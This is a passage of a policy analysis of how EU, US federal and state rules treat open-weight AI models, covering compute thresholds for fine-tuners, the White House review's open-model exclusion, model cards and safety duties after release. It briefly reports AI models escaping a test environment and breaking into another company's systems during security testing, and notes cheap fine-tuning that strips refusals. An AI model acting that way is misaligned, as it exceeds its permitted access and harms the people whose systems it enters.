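A stricter definition of openness might push developers to publish more, or it might make them stop trying to qualify. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a game between a generalist, who has built a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who fine-tunes it for a particular field.

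The regulator moves first, setting a threshold θ on a scale of openness from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open) and a cost p that the generalist pays if its model falls below the threshold. The two firms then bargain over how to split their revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. More openness makes fine-tuning cheaper and moves the cost of running the model to the specialist. It also reduces the generalist's licensing income, and the generalist gains only reputation in return.

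By comparing the generalist's payoff at the threshold with its payoff from staying closed, Qiu and colleagues find the lowest cost that makes opening worthwhile. Rearranged, it is:

p = θ × [a₀ + (d − e − c) × a₁]

The model's performance is a₀ before fine-tuning and a₁ afterwards, and a₁ also equals the revenue the firms share. d is the generalist's share of that revenue under a closed release, e is its reputational gain per unit of performance, and c is the cost per unit of running the model. The first term in the brackets is the cost of preparing an open release. The second is the income the generalist gives up, less the reputation it gains and the running costs it avoids.

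Suppose the firms split revenue equally, e is 0.1, c is 0.01, and fine-tuning adds almost nothing. With the threshold halfway up the scale, the generalist opens a weak model (performance 0.1) only if the cost p is at least about 0.07, and a strong one (performance 1) only if p is at least about 0.7. If p is lower, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the cost. Doubling the threshold doubles the p needed for the generalist to open the model.

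Regulation can have three results in this game:

- If the threshold is high and p is too low, the generalist stays closed and both firms end up worse off. If both are very high, it withdraws the model from the market.
- If the model is weak, a moderate rule can make both firms better off, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase everyone's income.
- If the model is strong, a workable rule leads to more fine-tuning but moves income from the generalist to the specialist.

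The numbers are not calibrated to real companies, but they suggest that the EU exemption has little effect on whether developers open their models. In the example, p has to reach about 70% of the revenue the firms share before it changes that decision. A European developer that fails to qualify has to write two sets of documents, which costs most commercial developers far less than 70% of revenue. The exemption mainly benefits developers that already planned an open release.

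The same reasoning counts against raising the threshold to include training data, as Singapore's governance framework does according to Qiu and colleagues. A developer with valuable or legally risky data would rather write the documents than release the data. The Commission's tolerance of optional paid services, by contrast, encourages developers to open their models, since those that can still sell support give up less by doing so.

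The game reduces openness to one number, although the EU judges the licence, the business model and the published information separately. It assumes that more openness is generally beneficial and ignores safety risks, which are the reason the EU withdraws the exemption from the largest models. It also predicts that developers of strong models will prefer to keep them closed, which fits K3 badly. Competition between generalists, which the game omits, might explain why, because a newcomer can use open weights to win users from established companies.

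### The White House review

The US federal government excludes open models from its voluntary pre-release review. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order makes no exception for open weights, but officials included one in the framework they presented to leading AI companies on 4 August 2026.

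According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. During the review, the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch.

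*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. Axios's sources said it contains no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Outsiders also do not know which "trusted partners" will get early access to reviewed models. The White House had still not released the text in mid-October, when Conner (2026) reviewed the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions*.

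Everything known about the exclusion of open models therefore comes from people who saw or heard about the framework, and their accounts differ in detail. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for American open-weight models, while The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese ones are exempt too. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, adds that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump. It is also unclear how officials would treat a model that its developer first sells as a hosted service and opens months later, since a model's openness is only a plan until its weights are released.

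The exclusion matters more if the review is less voluntary than its name suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review amounts to licensing. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and launched the model broadly only after officials agreed. If these cases are a guide, a closed developer that refuses a review risks delay or worse, and an open developer escapes that pressure.

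### Should the review cover open models?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, mainly argues that a model's risks in ordinary use do not depend on whether its developer publishes the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason for the successor to need less testing. He adds that K3 also escaped a test environment, though it did not intrude on anyone else's systems.

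He answers two objections. The first is that testing is pointless because users can strip out an open model's safeguards. He replies that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat a closed model's safeguards too. This reply is weak, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. A better answer is that testers can strip out the safeguards themselves before release and test the model without them, which would show the government how dangerous the model is in the form attackers will use.

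The second objection is that a ban on a model that failed its review would be unenforceable, because people abroad would copy the weights within minutes. MacCarthy points out that most users depend on repositories such as Hugging Face or on large cloud companies, which US law can reach. A ban would keep ordinary businesses from using the model, though it would do less against a foreign intelligence service with its own servers. He concedes that dealing with foreign jurisdictions requires international cooperation, especially with China, and argues that requiring safety reviews for access to the US market would give Washington leverage. Such a mandatory programme would go far beyond what the order created.

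Supporters of the exclusion say the review is poorly suited to the open models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the review is a way for companies to cooperate before release and "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Chinese laboratories have little reason to submit models to the US government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution inferred that the administration fears a closed American oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials may want more American open models, which a month-long review would slow down.

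These arguments are convincing for Moonshot and Alibaba, but much less so for Meta, which attended the August meeting and could submit an open model as easily as a closed one. Some American developers might want a review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), smaller labs said that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit theirs. Letting them opt in would meet that concern without making anyone else wait, but it would also require telling them the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview, while a coalition of left- and right-wing groups called for publication of the rules.

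### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

The state laws have no comparable exemption for open models. They apply according to compute and revenue, so a developer stays covered even if it publishes its weights. California's SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. That definition fits downloadable weights at least as well as a hosted service. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must therefore publish its transparency report by the time it uploads the weights.

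An open release could move a developer into a lower tier of the FRONTIER Act only by reducing the developer's revenue. An American company that published the weights of a 10^26 FLOP model under Apache 2.0 could skip the White House review, but it would still have to provide a transparency report under California's rules and meet all the EU's obligations for systemic-risk providers.

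## Fine-tuning someone else's model without taking on its duties

A firm that fine-tunes a published model for its own product rarely takes on the original developer's duties in the EU. The AI Act lets a modifier become the provider of the version it makes, but does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act might cover some fine-tuners if it passed, depending on how a court read one definition.

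### The one-third rule

Take an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. A firm that fine-tunes the whole model on 1 billion tokens uses far less:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is one five-thousandth of the limit. If 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran at half their peak speed, they would finish in under four hours. To reach the limit, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would take the same chips about two years. A modifier that trains every weight can just check whether it used a third as many tokens as the original developer, because the parameter count cancels out of the comparison.

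Many firms instead train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen original model. Training the adapter takes roughly four operations per parameter per token, because firms don't have to calculate changes to the frozen weights.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed limit would have penalised people who modify large models. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach a third today and expects the rule to matter more as modifiers use more compute. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". The Commission enforces the rules, so a small firm can reasonably plan around its reading.

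The rule applies only to outsiders. If the original developer fine-tunes its own model, or pays a contractor to do so, the result is still the same model and the developer remains responsible for it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's hosted service, it can be harder to tell who the modifier is, so the Commission considers who controls the weights.

### When nobody knows the original compute

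If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines substitute the threshold for the model's category, which is 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that threshold.

| Original model | Original compute | Limit in FLOP | Limit in training tokens |
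|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, ordinary | Known: 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Same model | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 80 billion |
| 405 billion parameters, systemic-risk | Known: 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 trillion |
| Same model | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 1.4 trillion |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the limit is 63 times lower when the figure is missing. The 64 chips would reach it in twelve days, after 80 billion tokens. That is much more than a firm needs to teach a model its house style, but projects that teach a model a new language or profession could reach it. EPFL, a Swiss university, used about 48 billion tokens in 2023 to train Meditron-70B, a medical version of Llama 2.

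The substitute figure is strict because it is calculated as if the original model had only just qualified for its category. It also undoes the equal treatment the Commission wanted, because the limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the same for models of every size. It allows fine-tuning on about 790 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model but only 80 billion for one ten times larger.

For models near the systemic-risk threshold, the fine-tuning limit depends heavily on classification. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and no published token count. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model and nobody can estimate its compute, a modifier can use about 53 billion tokens. If it is a systemic-risk model, the limit is 5.3 trillion. The modifier of a more dangerous model could therefore use a hundred times as many tokens, although it would also take on much heavier duties if it exceeded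 the limit.

The AI Act does little to help modifiers find the missing figure. The figure belongs in the technical file, which exempt open developers don't have to write and other developers have to show only to the authorities. The European Commission says the documents for downstream firms cover matters such as architecture, parameters and the origin of the data.

A firm that modifies a model should therefore try to estimate the original model's training compute before accepting the lower limit. Under the guidelines, it may use any method it believes is accurate within 30%, provided it records its assumptions. If the token count is missing, the firm can multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved.

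Even a minimum figure for the original model's training compute would help, because a modification that uses less than a third of the minimum must also use less than a third of the true figure. The Commission's template for the public summary of training content asks developers to report the amount of text in broad bands, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens. If the developer of a 70-billion-parameter model selected that band, training took at least 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the modifier can train on about 3.3 trillion tokens before reaching a third of that. The guidelines don't mention this method.

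### Duties above the limit

A firm that goes over the limit with an ordinary general-purpose model has to add only its own changes to the existing technical documentation, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the new training data. A firm based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Any firm that publishes its version on terms that meet the open-source conditions should be able to use the open-source exemption too.

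If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the modifier takes on all the notification and safety duties of a systemic-risk provider. The guidelines limit the paperwork to the modification, but not the safety duties. Those would be hard to limit, because nobody can test a modification for dangerous capabilities separately from the model that contains it.

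A modifier can also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk one, since the original training counts towards the new version's total compute. With the 70-billion-parameter model, this would take another 8.8 trillion tokens, by which point the firm would already be a provider. But if the original used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 1.5 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25 even though the modifier used only a sixth of the original compute. The original developer never crossed the threshold, and the modifier is not a provider under the one-third rule, so it is unclear who has to notify the Commission. The Commission could apply its broader test and find that the model's systemic risk has changed significantly.

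### Changing the product but not the model

Many firms can avoid the question by not changing the weights. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of an AI model were sparse and often borrowed from definitions of a system. They propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, while the system also includes the interface and everything else around the model.

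Under this definition, a LoRA adapter is part of the model, because it contains trained parameters and does nothing on its own. The model does not include standing instructions, the temperature setting (which controls how random the answers are) or any database that it searches. Filters that screen prompts or answers are borderline, since some are simple rules and others are trained models.

This is a proposal, not law, but it fits the AI Act's recitals, which treat a model as a component that needs an interface before it becomes a system. For example, a small firm building an assistant for caseworkers at a benefits agency has to keep a record of the compute if it fine-tunes the model on benefits law. If it instead puts the same legal texts in a searchable database, it has not modified the model and has no compute to count under the one-third rule. The database is also easier to update when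 the law changes.

The firm may still have duties for the system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the provider of a system and the provider of its model can be different companies, each with its own obligations. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a system can move into a higher risk category when someone uses it for a new purpose. If the agency began using the assistant to decide who is eligible for benefits, the system would probably become high-risk, even if nobody had changed the weights. Most integrators are more likely to take on new duties this way than by crossing the one-third limit.

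### Small changes that make a model more dangerous

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. A firm could fine-tune a model on a few million tokens of laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens, or train it to stop refusing harmful requests, using less than a millionth of the original compute. This might be a significant change in systemic risk under the Commission's broad test, but it is far below the one-third threshold, and nothing in the FAQ suggests that the Commission would make an exception.

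Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, considered measuring the change in behaviour instead. The Commission's research centre published the study, though it does not represent the Commission's position. One of their methods scores the model on four broad cognitive abilities before and after the modification, and adds up the differences:

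d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original scores and C₁′ to C₄′ the new ones. The regulator would treat the result as a new model if d exceeded some value.

The other method gives both versions the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree, after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

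Suppose each version answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree on about 65% of the questions, mostly because both would often be right. If they agree on 90% instead, κ is about 0.71. A κ of 1 would mean that the versions always chose the same answer with full confidence.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores, because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. Those scores make sense for deciding whether a model is still general-purpose, but they would miss the pathogen example, because a model can learn a set of laboratory protocols without becoming noticeably better at reasoning or comprehension. Comparing individual answers would work better if the regulator included questions about pathogens. Neither method is well suited to detecting fine-tuning that only stops a model from refusing questions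 it could already answer. The study leaves such changes in a model's tendencies to future work, sets no thresholds and reports no experiments.

Behavioural tests would also cost small modifiers much more than a calculation. The firm that fine-tunes a model on benefits law would have to test every new version to prove that nothing important had changed. Asking what data the modifier used might be a better supplement to the one-third rule. A firm knows if it has trained a model on pathogen protocols, and a rule aimed at such data would not apply to the benefits firm.

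Responsibility for small but dangerous changes currently depends on the original model. The Commission shifts the safety duties to modifiers whose changes exceed the limit because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen such large changes. This implies that the provider of a systemic-risk model should foresee smaller changes, including cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the Act's model rules require neither its developer nor the modifier to test for dangerous capabilities.

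### Merged, distilled and compressed models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and requires almost no compute. According to the European Commission, the compute used to train the original models counts towards the merged model's total. Merging two independently trained models of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model with a total of 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold even though both original models are below it.

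People usually merge fine-tuned versions of the same original, because independently trained weights rarely combine well. The shared original should count only once, since its developer trained it once, but the guidelines do not state this. They also do not specify whether the one-third rule counts only the merging or also the training behind the weights that the modifier adds. A hobbyist who merges two lightly fine-tuned versions of one model is safe under either interpretation if the shared original counts once. A firm that merges in weights from someone else's multi-trillion-token training run should ask the AI Office first.

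Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's developer doesn't have to count the compute that trained the teacher. But when checking whether the student meets the systemic-risk threshold, the developer must count the compute used to generate training text, including text it discarded, unless the text is publicly available.

For example, suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher generates 100 billion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and training the student takes 4.8 × 10^21. If the student was an existing model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit for a modifier is 2.4 × 10^23, more than ten times the combined compute. If the student started from random weights, the firm has developed a new model and must check it against the general-purpose threshold of 10^23. The combined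 compute is well below that threshold too.

Distillation is therefore a bigger gap in the compute rules than merging. A student model can acquire much of the ability of a model trained with far more compute, while the student's developer counts almost none of that compute. A capable student trained with less than 10^23 FLOP could still be a general-purpose model, since that threshold is only indicative, but its developer would have little reason to suspect it.

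Compressed copies are the easiest case to decide. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. Pacchiardi and colleagues count both as changes to the model, but expect them mostly to make it worse. Both can take little or no training, so someone who uploads a compressed copy of a published model should not become its provider. Converting the file to another format does not change the model's behaviour.

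### Models that their developers keep out of the EU

A company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution and use, and another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

This is worse than crossing the one-third limit with a modification, because the company can't limit its documentation to its own changes. It would need to describe training it did not carry out and publish a summary of data it may never have seen. The open-source exemption would probably not help, since a licence that bars use in the EU is not free and open-source in the Act's sense. If the model poses systemic risk, the company would also take on the safety duties. It may also be breaching the licence.

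If the developer released the model outside the EU without excluding the EU market, the developer itself becomes the provider once someone puts a system containing the model on that market. An integrator should therefore check for a geographic restriction before doing any calculations.

### Fine-tuning under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has no one-third rule. The bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using computing power above that threshold.

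Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a five-person firm fine-tunes it with 10^21 more. On a broad reading, the firm becomes a frontier developer, because fine-tuning is a form of training and the original run counts toward the 10^26 threshold even if another developer did it. Since the lowest tier has no revenue or spending test, the firm would have to publish a transparency report when it released its version and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

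On a narrow reading, the threshold applies only to the computing power the company itself used. The company used a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so it would not be covered. The words about later fine-tuning would still have a purpose, because they would stop a large laboratory from splitting one model's training into several runs that each stay below 10^26.

California's SB 53 supports the narrow reading more clearly. Its compute count is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model. A firm that downloads a finished model has not used the compute that went into it. The FRONTIER Act's definition lacks that phrase. A court could infer either that Congress wanted a broader law or that the drafters merely shortened the sentence.

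The narrow reading seems better. The broad one would make every hobbyist who publishes an adapter for such a model a frontier developer, and the bill requires the Under Secretary of Commerce to set thresholds that leave out developers whose activities do not present catastrophic risk. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, and raising them would not solve this problem, because a fine-tuned version's total would always include the original's. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "by that entity" after "computing power". No open-weight model clearly exceeds 10^26 operations yet, so Congress has time to make the change.

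The bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. It gives as examples adding a feature, enabling a new way to fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. None of these needs much compute, so using the term in a sentence about counting training operations adds to the confusion. SB 53 uses "material modifications" in the equivalent sentence, but the FRONTIER Act uses that phrase only for changes to a safety framework.

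The definition makes more sense for transparency reports. A developer that first sells a model as a hosted service and later publishes the weights may have to issue a new report by the day of publication. The developer may have judged the model safe on the assumption that it could block accounts and monitor prompts. It is less clear when releasing weights makes a new assessment necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria, and could require an assessment for every first release of a frontier model's weights.

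The bill's list of critical safety incidents is also hard to apply to published weights, because it includes any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights. Apache 2.0 authorises everyone to modify the model, but if a licence forbids certain modifications, a user who breaks it might cause a reportable incident. The drafters probably had hackers in mind. The list should be limited to nonpublic weights, as the bill's cybersecurity requirement already is.

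### What model cards tell modifiers

A modifier's main source of information is usually the model card, the page that describes a model in a repository. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Information | Models | Share |
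|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

The share of models with safety information is weak evidence of testing. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, which can show that a developer mentioned a subject but not that anyone tested for it. They found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks for 256 models. Many model cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't explain how the developer tested it or when its safeguards fail. More popular models did not have better documentation. The amount of documentation depended mainly on the developer, with Meta and Google using many more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

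Developers also rarely disclose consistently whether they trained a model on another model's outputs. A modifier may therefore be unable to tell whether its base model was distilled from another, or whose terms apply. DeepSeek's distilled models, for instance, come under both the MIT licence and the licences of the models DeepSeek started from. Seventy-five of the 500 models had no explicit licence, and a firm that wants to sell to public bodies would do well to avoid those.

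Use policies can be confusing even when they exist. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards do not mention it, and most of the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits any use. Chae and colleagues doubt that a developer can enforce such a policy unless it is part of the licence. They propose licences designed for model weights and a standard safety card that would cover a model's ancestry.

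The study did not count how many model cards give the training compute or the number of tokens, so it is unknown how many modifiers have to use the lower EU limit. A developer could make that unnecessary by adding one line to the card with the total training FLOP.

### How developers on Hugging Face have responded

Few developers mention the AI Act. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million repository cards for references to the Act and classified the matches by hand. The cards covered public models, datasets and demo applications created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine. The researchers found relevant mentions in English in only 1,394 cards (0.033%), 41 discussions and 132 commit messages, the notes that accompany changes to a repository.

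Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see a large gap in documented compliance that calls for immediate action, such as automatic checks by Hugging Face. But their figures are weak evidence of illegality, because a developer can meet its obligations without naming the Act, and under the one-third rule someone who uploads an ordinary fine-tuned model usually has no obligations as a provider. The researchers did not try to determine which repositories had obligations.

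Of the 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners declared that their model complied, and others said that compliance was up to users in the EU. Few explained how they had met a requirement. A bare assurance is of little use to a modifier, because it contains neither the compute figure nor the information about data that the modifier might need for its own documents.

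Only nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner argued that its model was not general-purpose because its training compute was below 10^23 FLOP. It attributed this threshold to the Act, but the figure comes from the Commission's guidelines and is only indicative. Even a correct claim would settle only the duties for general-purpose models, not those for a system built with the model.

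Users have not been effective watchdogs either. Fifteen discussions alleged violations of the Act, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three of those ten. Four of the remaining five concerned licences and copyright.

Modifiers also face the risk that the original model will be withdrawn. According to one discussion, the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two widely used image models, announced that it had deprecated both, partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. Existing copies still work, but a firm that has built on a withdrawn model may no longer find its model card or licence online, so it should save both on the day it downloads the weights.

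## Meeting safety duties once the weights are public

A developer that publishes its weights can meet nearly every safety duty in the EU and US frontier rules, but it has to do most of the work before publication. Afterwards it can issue warnings, reports and corrected versions, but it cannot monitor private copies or take them back. The duties are hard to meet for a model that is safe only while its built-in safeguards hold, because an open-weight developer can't back up those safeguards with monitoring and account bans, as a closed developer can. It may have to keep such a model's weights private.

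The most detailed duties are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission. The Code is voluntary, but providers of systemic-risk models can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission lists Mistral, OpenAI, Google and IBM among the signatories, all of which have published open-weight models. Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, so they would have to show compliance some other way. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They therefore wrote the text with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mind, although it also covers a startup whose model just crosses 10^25 FLOP.

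California's SB 53 mostly requires a large developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would mostly require the same, but would add audits and emergency orders.

| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Can meet it | Can review it every year |
| Risk assessment | Can meet it, if it tests the model without safeguards | Can reassess, but cannot change existing copies |
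| Outside evaluation | Can meet it | Easier, but too late to stop the release |
| Transparency report | Must publish by release day | Can update it |
| Weight security | Can meet it | Duty ends for the published weights |
| Incident reporting | Can set up channels | Only for incidents it learns of |
| Monitoring | Can prepare it | Own services and public sources only |
| Corrective action | Can change or withhold the model | Can withdraw its own files, but not recall copies |
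| Suspension order (bill) | Can comply, and the order works | Can comply, but copies keep running |

### Deciding whether to publish

Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The EU Code also requires a framework, which must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, include at least one tier the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier calls for. The developer must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release.

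Any developer can write such a framework, but an open-weight developer should not copy one from a closed laboratory. A closed developer can promise to screen users and monitor prompts once its models reach the next tier. Because an open-weight developer can do neither after publishing the weights, it needs to state in its framework the tier at which it will stop publishing them. If it promises measures it cannot carry out, it will break its own framework, which is a violation under SB 53 and would be one under the federal bill.

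For the risk assessment, the Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case someone bypasses or disables the safeguards. In its report to the AI Office, the developer compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Both estimates matter for a hosted model, but the second should be decisive for downloadable weights, since the developer has to expect that some users will remove the safeguards.

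Under the Code, a developer may then proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, taking the release strategy into account. An open-weight developer may be unable to meet this duty. Suppose tests show that a model without its safeguards would give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer might still justify a hosted service with filters and vetted users, but to publish the weights, it would first have to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself.

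The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it has to justify them to the AI Office, so a lenient developer could accept a high level of risk. SB 53 sets no level of acceptable risk. Under the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, a licensed verifier would assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but only for very large developers. An open-weight developer could count cheaper research and wider access among the benefits, which would leave the verifier a lot of discretion.

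Developers often compare a new model with those already available. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. It released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. The FRONTIER Act would weaken this argument. The bill excludes already public information from catastrophic risk only if the public source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's open model gives them too. That would stop each release from justifying the next, but it would also make developers responsible for information that anyone can already get from another model.

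The Code reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have been through the full assessment, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The new model's developer then does not need an outside evaluation or a public summary of its report. This could help a startup whose model only just crosses 10^25 FLOP, but the startup has to know the reference model's architecture, abilities and safeguards well, and a rival's weights and model card will rarely provide enough information.

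### Outside evaluation and reports

The Code requires independent evaluators to test a model before release unless it qualifies as similarly safe. The developer must look for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. For most evaluations, the Code considers at least another 20 business days appropriate. Done one after the other, these steps take eight weeks, but a startup can save four weeks by opening the call during training. If no qualified evaluator comes forward, the developer may proceed without one but must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty about the risk.

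Outside evaluation gets easier once the weights are public. The Code requires developers to give a number of independent evaluators free access to a released model, and allows them to do this by making the weights downloadable. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that, of the studies it assessed, most that fine-tuned models or examined their internals required the weights. But evaluators are also supposed to get the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may not have published. And an evaluator who discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can warn people and influence the next model, but cannot undo the release.

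In the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, a third party with no financial interest in the developer would check whether the company had followed its framework. The auditor would need access to staff and internal records, so having the weights would help very little.

Publishing the transparency report is the easiest duty to meet. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the report contains basic information such as supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions. For an open-weight model, those restrictions will mostly be the licence terms. Large developers must add their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third parties took part.

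The EU counterpart, the Model Report, goes to the AI Office and is much longer. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. Small and mid-sized companies may give less detail. If one of these conditions is met, a closed developer can restrict access to its model. An open-weight developer can only update the report, so it should hesitate to release the weights if it expects any of the conditions to be met soon.

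A developer that starts with a hosted service and later decides to publish the weights should expect to repeat the full assessment before publishing. The Code requires this before a deliberate change reaches the market if the change undermines the developer's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, and publishing the weights could easily do that.

### Weight security

The security duty ends once the developer publishes the weights, which is sensible because anyone can then download them. The FRONTIER Act covers how large developers secure "nonpublic model weights", SB 53 refers to unreleased weights, and the Code's duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

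Until then, an open-weight developer has the same duty as a closed one. The Code's measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, and background checks on staff who could obtain them. A developer that plans to publish still needs these measures, because a thief could leak the weights before it has finished testing and decided whether to release them. The developer may also keep other weights private, such as those of its next model or of a test version that never refuses requests.

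The Code exempts a model from the security duty entirely if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. Each strong open release can therefore exempt other developers' weaker models, including closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Anthropic would be rash to claim the exemption on that basis, because a model with a lower general score can still be better at cyberattacks or biology. A startup whose model is less capable than K3 in every relevant area would have a much better claim, even if it never published its weights.

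### Monitoring and incident reports

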